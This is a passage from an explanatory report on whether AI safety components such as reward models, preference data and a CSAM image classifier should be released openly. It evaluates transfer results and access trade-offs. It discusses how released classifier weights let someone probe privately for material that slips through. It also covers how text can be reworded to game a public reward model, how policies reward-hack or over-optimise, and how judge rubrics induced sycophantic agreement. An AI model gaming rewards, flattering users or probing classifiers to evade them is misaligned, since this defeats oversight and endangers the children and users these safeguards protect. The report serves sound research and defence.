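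Other instructions affect the scores less obviously. Annotators had to consider whether code had enough comments, so a reward model trained on their judgements may favour heavily commented code. An outsider who hasn't seen the guidelines could easily mistake this preference for an accident of training.

Even the guidelines don't fully explain the labels. Scale AI's annotators, who handled general questions, science and code, often gave clear preferences. Annotators from another company, Translated, handled the other languages and gave many more scores near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training was the reason, a team would need the vendors' training materials as well as the guidelines to collect comparable data. Lambert mentions HelpSteer in the same sentence as his claim,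 so he evidently doesn't regard it as a complete exception, but he doesn't say what is missing.

Cost helps to explain why so few teams publish such data. According to Lambert, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with deliveries typically spread over six weeks, and the buyer may throw out much of the early data. Large developers can spend millions of dollars on data that never reach a final model. Skywork's nine-month annotation project cost much less, at under $100,000. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang estimated that data labelling for leading models released in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for training. That estimate covers all labelling, not only preference data.

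A team willing to share such an expensive dataset may not have the right to. Lambert warns that vendors' default contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing the data they bought. Laboratories also rarely publish their instructions to annotators. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a copy he recovered.

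Many teams use judgements from language models instead. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert credits synthetic data with opening post-training to groups that could not afford human data. Such data are also easier to publish. However, the publisher Manning, in its summary of a chapter on synthetic data, gives the rule of thumb that synthetic preferences are less noisy than human ones but more biased. Collecting more pairs averages out noise but does not remove a judge's bias. Wang and colleagues note, for instance, that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers. They also note that OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of datasets that GPT-4 labelled.

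### Constitutions and model specifications

Published documents that set out how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, are partial recipes. Readers can see the intended values more easily in such a document than in a million preference pairs, and can object to them. In Constitutional AI, which Manning describes as the earliest large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF, a model uses written principles to revise answers and choose between them. But another team with the same principles would still have to decide which prompts to use, which model should judge and how many examples to devote to each principle.

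*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes how one team turned a written framework into training data. Experts submitted prompts and compared several models' responses, shown in random order. They labelled each response great, acceptable or unacceptable and sometimes wrote a better one. A different group of experts could follow the same framework and still submit different prompts.

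The wording of a judge's instructions also matters. For values such as supportiveness and empathy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote one scoring guide that emphasised the value and another that suppressed it, then trained a small Llama model against each. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressed ones. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it; with random values, the effects went in both directions. Still, including supportiveness in a constitution does not determine how a judge should weigh it against correcting the user.

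Olmo 3 shows how much else a constitution can leave open. Its two 7-billion-parameter assistants, Think and Instruct, share a base model and draw their safety prompts from the same three public datasets. Those prompts supply about 6% of the released DPO pairs for Think and 10% for Instruct. On Ai2's safety tests, the finished Think model scores 70.7 and Instruct scores 87.6. The two also differ in their example answers and in whether they reason before replying, so the share of safety data may not be the cause. But the same constitution could have described the aims of both models, and a reader could not have predicted the 17-point gap from it.

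Lambert calls the link between data and behaviour "largely unaudited" for models like OpenAI's, because outsiders cannot check whether the trained model reflects the instructions given to annotators. They can test a model against its published specification, but if it falls short, they cannot tell whether the instructions, the labels or the training went wrong.

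## The case for restricted access

Publishing some safety components, whether as weights or as recipes, may do more harm than good, and their developers release neither the weights nor the training data. Outsiders can then only query a hosted version of the component or, as with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the assistant that the component guards. The case for restricting access is strongest when the training data are illegal to possess or when publication would help people defeat the component.

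### A classifier trained on illegal images

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI built it with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material. Vetted organisations can use it for free through OpenAI's servers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI describes it as the first broadly available classifier with a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

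Many platforms use hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points out that a newly made image has no fingerprint on file. Generative AI has led to a surge in new images, which a classifier can flag even if nobody has seen them before.

The child sexual abuse images used to train a classifier can't be part of a public recipe. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, and every viewing harms the children in them again, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. OpenAI got controlled access to data from past cases through its partnership with NCMEC. Another developer would need a similar arrangement, and its classifier might still differ from OpenAI's. Rodriguez and colleagues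 think classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, probably perform differently.

Developers can build a detector for child sexual abuse images without training it on real ones. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, describe proxy systems, which combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. A team could in principle publish the whole recipe for such a system. However, proxy systems can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity isn't explicit, and a model trained on real cases can catch some of these cases. Requiring a public recipe would therefore mean accepting a detector with these known weaknesses.

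A developer might withhold the weights to prevent misuse, since hosted access lets the provider choose its users. The ban on possessing the images doesn't by itself explain that decision. To get approval for OpenAI's classifier, an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides both, so a small platform can qualify without buying a review system, though it still needs people to look at the images.

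### Offline and online evaluation

OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, a document that describes a model's purpose, performance and failures. The card has separate sections for offline and online evaluation. In an offline evaluation, the developer runs the classifier on a fixed set of images whose correct labels are known. This measures recall, the share of abusive images it catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In an online evaluation, the classifier runs on images that users upload, and people review the ones it flags. This measures precision under real conditions, but measuring recall also requires someone to look for abuse among the images the classifier passed.

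Precision can differ greatly between the two because abusive images are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others:

| | Labelled test set | Live uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images | 10,000 | 100 |
| Other images | 10,000 | 999,900 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 99.9% | About 8% |

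A platform that planned its review team using test-set results would expect nearly every flag to be right. On live uploads, about eleven in twelve of the same classifier's flags would be wrong.

OpenAI's main result, as Newsroom America reports it, is an estimate that on user uploads the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also says that a flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first estimate. If the same number of abusive images is spread over 52% as many flags, each flag is 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be right. Reviewers would have about half as many flagged images to check, but the result doesn't show that the classifier catches more abuse, and it leaves out any images that both tools miss.

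Three companies that tested the classifier early each reported a different kind of figure. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision only for the flags most likely to be right. The video company invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on its rules for banning people. SafetyKit, a moderation company, measured recall for one type of material and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

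### What commentators praised and what they found missing

Seven months before the release, François and colleagues had complained that nobody could say how well child-safety classifiers worked. They counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, so the providers faced little competitive pressure to publish results. They had also seen organisations give up on such tools for lack of a way to evaluate them. They argued that results were missing partly because no company wanted to be the first to publish imperfect figures, with no competitor's figures for comparison.

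ROOST calls OpenAI's model card the first for any CSAM classifier, and Rodriguez and colleagues praise its detail on the trade-off between precision and recall. A platform needs this detail to choose a threshold, because a lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent images for review.

The card also reports results by age, race and sex. The main signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test set reflects real cases. They credit OpenAI with disclosing the gap but expect it to investigate the cause and show improvement. A platform concerned about this gap can't easily choose a better product, since the other providers publish nothing comparable and may do worse.

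The commentators also found gaps in the card's evidence. US racial categories don't measure skin tone or other physical features, so they are a crude way to find out which images the classifier handles badly. ROOST says that OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and says it has not yet tested the classifier on video. ROOST also calls for shared, independent benchmarks, which no single company can provide.

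Camille François, who co-wrote both articles, is not independent of the launch. She is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop, so the articles' criticism is stronger evidence than their praise.

### How publication could help misuse

Someone who has a classifier's weights can test material against it in private, as often as they like, to find out what gets through. A hosted service makes this harder because the provider can limit queries, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, and vetting users makes it harder still.

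François and colleagues address a narrower version of this worry, that a model card might help people evade detection. They reply that security specialists advise against relying on secrecy, since adversaries find weaknesses anyway. The specialists recommend "defense in depth", meaning several safeguards arranged so that beating one isn't enough. This is a good answer for model cards, because someone who knows that a classifier misses 10% of some group of images still doesn't know which ones, but it is weaker for weights, which would let an attacker check each image. Releasing either would do less harm to a platform that also uses hash matching, user reports and human review.

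The argument for secrecy is weaker for text classifiers. Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral are already public, so withholding another text classifier mainly protects the products that use it. Their developers can also start from public weights and keep their thresholds and further training private.

Training data that pair harmful prompts with safe replies teach a model what to refuse, but they can also help someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse. The added risk of releasing such data depends on what is already public. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues took all their prompts from public datasets, so another set of similar prompts would make little difference. Data for response classifiers such as HaloGuard 2.0 are more sensitive because they include harmful answers as well as requests. A team could publish its prompts, categories and labelling rules and withhold only the answers that contain dangerous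 information.

### Public and hidden reward models

Publishing a reward model encourages people to train or write for a high score instead of for quality. One commenter "hesitantly" disagreed with the forum post that urged laboratories to open their reward models. The commenter expected developers to over-optimise against released reward models and cause a backlash that might outweigh the benefits, and preferred releasing the language models already trained on those rewards.

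The post's author asked whether the worry was that less competent organisations would overfit to the reward model and produce worse assistants than OpenAI or Anthropic. If so, they thought the objection was fair, and a reason to open the full model as well. They also expected completely unaligned models to provoke more backlash than imperfectly aligned ones.

The commenter also said that people who want a language model to repeat their ideas could reword dishonest text until the reward model ranked it highly, much as website owners write for search engines. Over-optimisation can happen with a private reward model too, since any developer can train too hard against its own, but rewording text to suit a reward model is much easier when the model is public.

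Another reply accepted this point and suggested publishing one reward function for training and keeping a second hidden for testing. The thread didn't work out the details, but a developer could train a policy model against the public reward function, then send the model's responses to whoever held the hidden one. If the public score rose while the hidden score stayed flat or fell, the policy model would probably have learned to exploit mistakes in the public reward function.

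This works only if the two reward models make different mistakes. If both came from the same base model and the same preference data, they might both overrate long answers, and the hidden score would rise along with the public one. Liu and colleagues found that many leading reward models overlap in this way, so building one that doesn't would take some effort.

The hidden model also becomes less useful each time its holder reports a score. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a policy model, and their hidden scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring version will be about 1.9 points above the average by luck alone. A developer who keeps that version and reports its score will appear to have made progress. The holder could limit this by restricting submissions or reporting only whether a version passed.

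A hidden test reward model would help detect over-optimisation but wouldn't stop people from tailoring text to the public model. To prevent that, a service that ranks text would have to use a private reward model in its live product. Developers would also have to trust whoever held the hidden model, which is a problem with hosted access in general.

### Dependence on the provider

The main objection to restricted access is that users depend on the provider to keep the component stable, keep it available and measure it honestly. OpenAI, for example, says in its guide to its moderation models that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its general moderation service, and that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration. If a platform blocks everything that scores above 0.8 and a new version gives slightly higher scores, the platform will block more content without changing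 its rule. The CSAM classifier's technical name, like the general model's, ends in "latest", which suggests that the classifier may change too.

For ordinary content, a platform can guard against this by periodically retesting the classifier on a set of labelled examples. It can't do this with CSAM, because it isn't allowed to collect abuse images for testing, and OpenAI's guide tells users never to submit known CSAM. The platform can still track the share of flags that its reviewers confirm. If that share fell from one in four to one in ten, either the classifier or what people were uploading would have changed. A rise in missed images would be much harder to notice.

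If OpenAI withdrew the classifier, Coop would make the loss less disruptive, because organisations run the software themselves and can connect other detectors, such as Google's Content Safety API, to the same review queue. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also directs developers to Google's tool and to Safer, from the nonprofit Thorn. But there are few classifiers for new material, so a platform that lost access to one would have little choice of replacement.

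The figures for OpenAI's classifier come from the company and its early partners. The poor result for images of Black children suggests that OpenAI was willing to report unfavorable findings, but outsiders can't repeat the test. The access conditions make independent study harder, since a university researcher who wanted to audit the classifier might have no user uploads to review and report.

François and colleagues propose closed evaluation servers to deal with this. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, its British counterpart, would hold a set of verified images. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive results broken down by type of content, demographic group and origin. Hospitals and researchers already use similar arrangements for sensitive medical data. Several providers could then publish comparable figures without anyone else having to see or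 possess the images. However, the results would apply only to the version submitted, so a provider would have to submit each new version of its classifier for testing.

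## Does a reward model work with another policy model?

The case for sharing reward-model weights assumes that a reward model built around one policy model gives useful scores to another. The scores are usually useful for picking the best of several finished responses, but they are much less dependable for reinforcement learning, even when the reward model does well on benchmarks. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the same reward models in both roles with one policy model, so their results compare the two uses directly.

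### Choosing among finished responses

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, keeping to the question, and questions with several right answers. In the first five areas, the reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and gets a point only if it scores the good one highest, so random scores would earn 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had never been public, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them.

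To test whether these scores predict anything useful, Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning but before any later training. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, which cover mathematics, code, reasoning, factual recall and instruction-following. For each of 113 reward models, the team took the response it scored highest for each prompt and graded that response. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result in this best-of-16 selection was 0.87.

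Someone who needs a reward model for best-of-N can therefore choose largely by benchmark score, though the evidence comes from one fairly weak policy model. The team also tried three stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but so many of these models' 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. Comparing reward models on a strong policy model would require harder tests.

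### Training a policy model from another lineage

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The prompts came from the Tülu 3 preference data. Before PPO, the policy model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version that Ai2 had trained on the same preference data with DPO, without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

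| Reward model started from | Preference data | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Tülu 3 8B checkpoint | Tülu 3, some with Skywork added | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3, some with Skywork added | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 with flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

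The last two columns average different sets of tests, so values should be compared within a column, not across them. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16 selection. But in PPO they improved the policy model by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the nine in the first row improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. Within the first row, the benchmark score made little difference to the PPO result. The reward model that scored 49.8 raised the policy model to 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 raised it to 59.8.

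Two reward models were trained from Tülu 3 8B SFT on the Tülu 3 preference pairs, for one epoch at the same learning rate. PPO with these reward models gave scores of 59.5 and 60.3. A third, trained the same way but from a Llama Instruct checkpoint, gave 56.4. The starting checkpoint alone therefore seems to account for three to four points, well above the 0.8-point difference between the first two runs.

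The prompts used to train the reward model also matter. A reward model that started from the right checkpoint but was trained only on Skywork's pairs gave a result of 58.5. The team attributes this to the PPO prompts being unlike those in the reward model's training data. Adding the Tülu 3 pairs to that data raised the result to 60.4.

Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and a third suite all put the Llama-based reward models at or near the top, so a user would not have learned of the gap from those benchmarks either.

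Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B share a pretrained base, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their post-training, which Meta did for the first and Ai2 for the second. In this experiment, a shared base was therefore not enough for a reward model to transfer between them. Reward models did transfer between stages of Tülu 3's post-training. Two that started from the final Tülu 3 checkpoint worked well with the earlier SFT checkpoint, with scores of 59.8 and 59.9.

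The team did not establish why. One clue is that reward models tend to favour text like that written by the model they were built on. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Those built on Llama ranked Llama's responses somewhat higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Tülu and Qwen. A Llama-based reward model might therefore train a Tülu policy model to write more like Llama, including in ways that don't help on the tests. But the preference was slight, and nobody has shown that it caused the poor PPO results.

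The experiment also covers only one policy model and three reward models from another post-training lineage. Every reward model uses the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads, because combining different tokenizers in PPO is complicated to implement. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a reward model built on Qwen or Gemma would work with a Llama policy model.

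### Taking the recipe

Malik and colleagues conclude that developers who plan to use PPO should "take the recipe" for a high-scoring reward model and fit it to their own training process, instead of using the checkpoint. In their runs, the highest-scoring of the 17 reward models was trained from Llama Instruct on the Tülu 3 and Skywork pairs together. It scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2, and the assistant trained with it using PPO scored 54.5. The same data and settings applied to Tülu 3 8B SFT produced a reward model that scored only 67.9 on RewardBench 2, but the assistant trained with that one scored 60.4.

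This advice is useful only if the recipe is available. Skywork's recommended Llama-based reward model scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, the highest of any model. Without a link to its preference pairs, a developer can download the checkpoint but can't easily retrain it from another starting point. The developer could instead have the downloaded model judge pairs of responses from their own policy model, then train a new reward model on those judgements. Malik and colleagues did not test this, and the new reward model would copy the old one's mistakes.

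Nor does the advice extend to best-of-N. In that role, the mismatched Llama-based checkpoints were better than any of the matched ones.

### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why a reward model can work well for selecting responses but poorly for training a policy model. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the responses a policy model is likely to write all get nearly the same score, the optimiser has little basis for making one more likely than another.

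Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance. For a prompt $x$, a policy model $\pi$ and a reward model $r$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy model's responses to that prompt. The reward model supplies the scores, but the policy model determines how much each one counts, so the variance belongs to the pair and not to the reward model alone.

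Their first theorem gives a minimum training time. Let $t$ be the time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by some fixed amount. Then

$$t \;\geq\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy model before training and the outer average is over the training prompts. The factor $c$ depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. The bound applies to the true reward, meaning what people actually want, as well as to the reward model's own score. It holds however accurately the reward model ranks responses. The proof starts from the known fact that low variance makes the gradient small, which means that each training step changes the policy model very little. Razin and colleagues then show that the gradient can't grow quickly either, so training remains slow for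 some time.

Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reward model scores them 1, 0.9 and −1. One policy model writes A half the time and C half the time, so its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Another writes A half the time and B half the time, so its scores have an average of 0.95 and a variance of 0.0025. Since 0.0025 to the power −1/3 is about 7.4, the minimum training time for the second policy model is about seven times as long, if $c$ is the same for both.

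This would matter little if A and B were almost equally good. But if people think B is much worse than A, the second policy model has a lot to learn, and a reward model with a perfect ranking hardly helps it. Multiplying every score by 20 would raise the variance from 0.0025 to 1, but it would also amplify the noise in the optimiser's gradient estimate, which comes from a limited sample of responses. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results.

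A second reward model might score A at 1, B at −1 and C at 0.9. Its scores would have a variance of 1 for the policy model that writes A and B, and 0.0025 for the one that writes A and C, the reverse of the first reward model. Another of the theorems generalizes this by showing that there are pairs of reward models and groups of initial policy models such that each reward model trains one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. In the proof, each reward model gives one good response a high score and everything else the same low score, so a policy model that almost never writes the favoured response gets nearly constant scores.

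The theorem proves that such mismatches can exist but doesn't show that they are common among released reward models. It assumes a simplified policy model in which every possible response has its own adjustable probability. The bound on training time applies to ordinary language models but assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

### Fitting a reward model to the policy model's own responses

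Razin and colleagues tested the role of variance by training five reward models for one policy model, which was based on EleutherAI's open model Pythia 2.8B. They varied the share of training prompts paired with the policy model's own responses from 100% to 0%. The remaining prompts kept their responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset of responses from many other models. Throughout, they used ArmoRM, a larger existing reward model, in place of human judgement.

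The reward model trained only on the policy model's responses had a reward variance of 0.630, twice the 0.314 of the one trained only on UltraFeedback's responses. It also ranked pairs of the policy model's responses correctly more often (66.0% against 58.7%), but it did worse on UltraFeedback's responses (63.0% against 76.2%). A benchmark made of other models' responses would therefore have favoured the reward model less suited to this policy model.

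The team also compressed ArmoRM's scores to make a reward model with a perfect ranking but a variance of only 0.111. It improved the policy model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across the five trained reward models and the compressed one, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the prompts, while accuracy on the policy model's responses had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models, because there were only six and one was deliberately built to be accurate with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, an inaccurate reward model stops improving the policy model sooner than an accurate one does, and can start to make it worse.

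These results suggest why a recipe can do better than a checkpoint. A developer with the recipe can train a reward model that separates the current policy model's responses well, while someone with only the weights gets whatever separation the original training produced.

### Matching public reward models to policy models

Razin and colleagues also used each of four public reward models to train several policy models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward models' scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Two came from Google's Gemma family, so unlike the RewardBench 2 experiment, this one paired reward models with policy models that had a different family and tokenizer. The researchers again used ArmoRM to measure the true improvement, and averaged three runs for each combination.

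No reward model was best for every policy model, and the most accurate was not always the most effective. RM-Gemma-2B, the lowest-scoring of the four, had the highest reward variance with every policy model, and training with it increased the score it gave the most. Because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest true improvement. A user therefore needs to check both accuracy and reward variance on responses from the policy model they plan to train.

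*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same mistake in a reward model can affect different policy models differently. In one simulation, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy model is initially much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one, training with the true rewards makes it concentrate on the mediocre response and stall there. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 gets the policy model to the best response sooner. The same mistake would make almost no difference to a policy model that almost never writes the mediocre response. Other mistakes are harmful, as in reward hacking.

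Ordinary benchmark accuracy counts all these mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues propose a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy model's average. Suppose that average is 0.3, and a reward model gives the better response 0.1 and the worse one 0.2. The ranking is wrong, but the measure ignores it because training would generally make both responses less likely.

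They then trained four small policy models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each. Their measure usually predicted the true improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version of accuracy correlated above 0.4 with the improvement, and some correlations were negative. A leaderboard is clearly a much weaker guide for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N, though the comparison with the 0.87 for best-of-N is only rough because the two studies used different models and kinds of correlation. The new measure requires sampling responses from the user's own policy model, which takes little compute compared with a full training run.

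### Off-the-shelf judges and the length of training

Instead of relying on benchmarks, a developer could run a short trial with each candidate reward model, but the one that looks best early in training may not stay best. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that read two stories and write which is better, instead of returning a score. They compared an off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with versions they had trained to judge stories. They then used each judge to train a Qwen3 policy model of the same size, which repeatedly wrote new pairs of stories and learned from the judge's choices through DPO.

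To measure the results, Raychev and colleagues trained a larger "gold" judge on stories ranked by Reddit votes. They converted its comparisons into Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

Training the judge first clearly helped when judges gave only a verdict. The policy model's rating peaked at 961 with the trained judge, against 476 with the off-the-shelf judge, and stayed higher throughout. When judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, the lead did not last. The policy model's rating reached 803 with the trained judge but fell to 501 by step 460, when the rating with the off-the-shelf judge was 542. A developer who saved the best checkpoint would therefore prefer the trained judge, while one who kept only the last checkpoint would slightly prefer the off-the-shelf judge.

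Accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict this. The trained reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 83.2% of pairs, compared with 60.0% for the off-the-shelf version. Reasoning judges were also more accurate than verdict-only judges at every size, but verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

The size of the policy model also affected how long a judge remained useful. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, policy models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Larger policy models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause. These early peaks didn't occur with the verdict-only judge, and the largest policy model was still near its best at step 450. A developer who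 moves to a larger policy model should at least recheck when to stop training.

The gold judge is a weak point in this evidence. The trained judges had learned from its labels, which gave them an advantage over the off-the-shelf judges in its ratings. High ratings also did not guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy model's highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. When a different judge compared stories from the verdict-only and reasoning setups, it preferred the verdict-only ones in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to settle which setup was better. Every model in the main experiments came from the Qwen3 family and the task was creative writing, so the study is better evidence about reusing a general-purpose judge than about moving one between families.

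### New kinds of preferences

A new policy model often comes with a new product, whose users ask different questions and want different answers. Then a reward model may rank responses badly, whichever way the developer uses it. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured this by training reward models on one preference dataset and testing them on others that were meant to capture the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct when it learned from each dataset's own labels:

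| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the reward model trained on HelpSteer3 beat guessing (50%) by only about half as much as one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. The gap was much smaller on UltraFeedback. Across both model families in the study and both helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points.

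The datasets differ in several ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People compared the responses in both, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of different annotators or different ideas of what is helpful. It still gives developers a reason to label a few hundred pairs from the new product before trusting a downloaded reward model.

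Le and colleagues also tried to make reward models transfer better. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes the reward model during training when its internal activations move far from those of the original pretrained model. This is meant to preserve general knowledge that training on one dataset might overwrite. They tested it on large models that learned from a smaller model's labels. On unfamiliar datasets, these reward models scored an average of 6.4 points below ones trained directly on the target data with ordinary training, and 5.5 points below with ANCHOR. ANCHOR also improved best-of-4 selection on UltraFeedback by an average of 2.2 points.

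Most of the gap remained, and in one case the method failed badly. A Qwen reward model trained on HelpSteer3 got 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of the smaller model that had supplied its labels. A recipe can include ANCHOR for only about 14% more training time, but someone who downloads a finished reward model would have to retrain it to add ANCHOR.

### Reusing imperfect reward models

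A borrowed reward model can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, provided that its judgments aren't final. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses several borrowed reward models to decide which responses to collect, and has people judge those responses. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which reward model is good. The paper also cites earlier work in which reward models trained in one language gave useful guidance in another.

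Their theory relies on the idea of coverage, which measures how well one policy model's responses include those that the best possible policy model $\pi^*$ would write:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Lower values are better, and the minimum is 1, when the two policy models are identical. If $\pi^*$ writes two responses equally often and $\pi$ writes them 90% and 10% of the time, the value is about 2.8. Huang and colleagues prove that, because RLHF includes a KL penalty, a policy model that scores close to the best possible on the full RLHF objective must also have good coverage. The developer can therefore collect responses from whichever candidate performs best, without separately searching for candidates that explore more widely.

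The practical version of the method starts with one candidate policy model for each borrowed reward model, plus the one in training. In each round, it estimates how often people prefer each candidate's responses to those of the policy model in training. It collects new responses mainly from the candidate with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries the others in case an early estimate was wrong. People compare the new responses, and the developer updates the policy model in training with DPO or a similar algorithm. Once no borrowed candidate beats that model, the method continues as ordinary online RLHF. A poor reward model therefore wastes some comparisons early on but doesn't limit the final result.

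Huang and colleagues report that the method worked on a summarisation task, but the test was small. The policy model was T5-small, with 80 million parameters, and a reward model based on Llama 3 8B provided the judgements in place of people. The borrowed rewards were two measures of similarity to expert summaries and the probabilities that two larger T5 models assigned to each summary. None was a general-purpose reward model like those Skywork publishes. The method also needs new human judgements throughout training, so it would reduce a team's annotation work but not remove the need for annotators.

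## Does a safety classifier work with another model or content policy?

A text classifier can guard almost any assistant, since it needs only text. But its labels may become less accurate if the new assistant writes differently, works in another language or takes actions as well as answering questions. A new product may also have different rules. Or it may have so little harmful traffic that most flags are wrong, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

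### Style and language

A response classifier learns from particular assistants' responses. Another assistant might repeat a dangerous request before refusing it, or answer half of it and add warnings, and a classifier that has seen few such replies may misjudge them. A classifier can have this kind of weakness and still score well on benchmarks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models and found that all were less accurate on unseen prompts than on public benchmark prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

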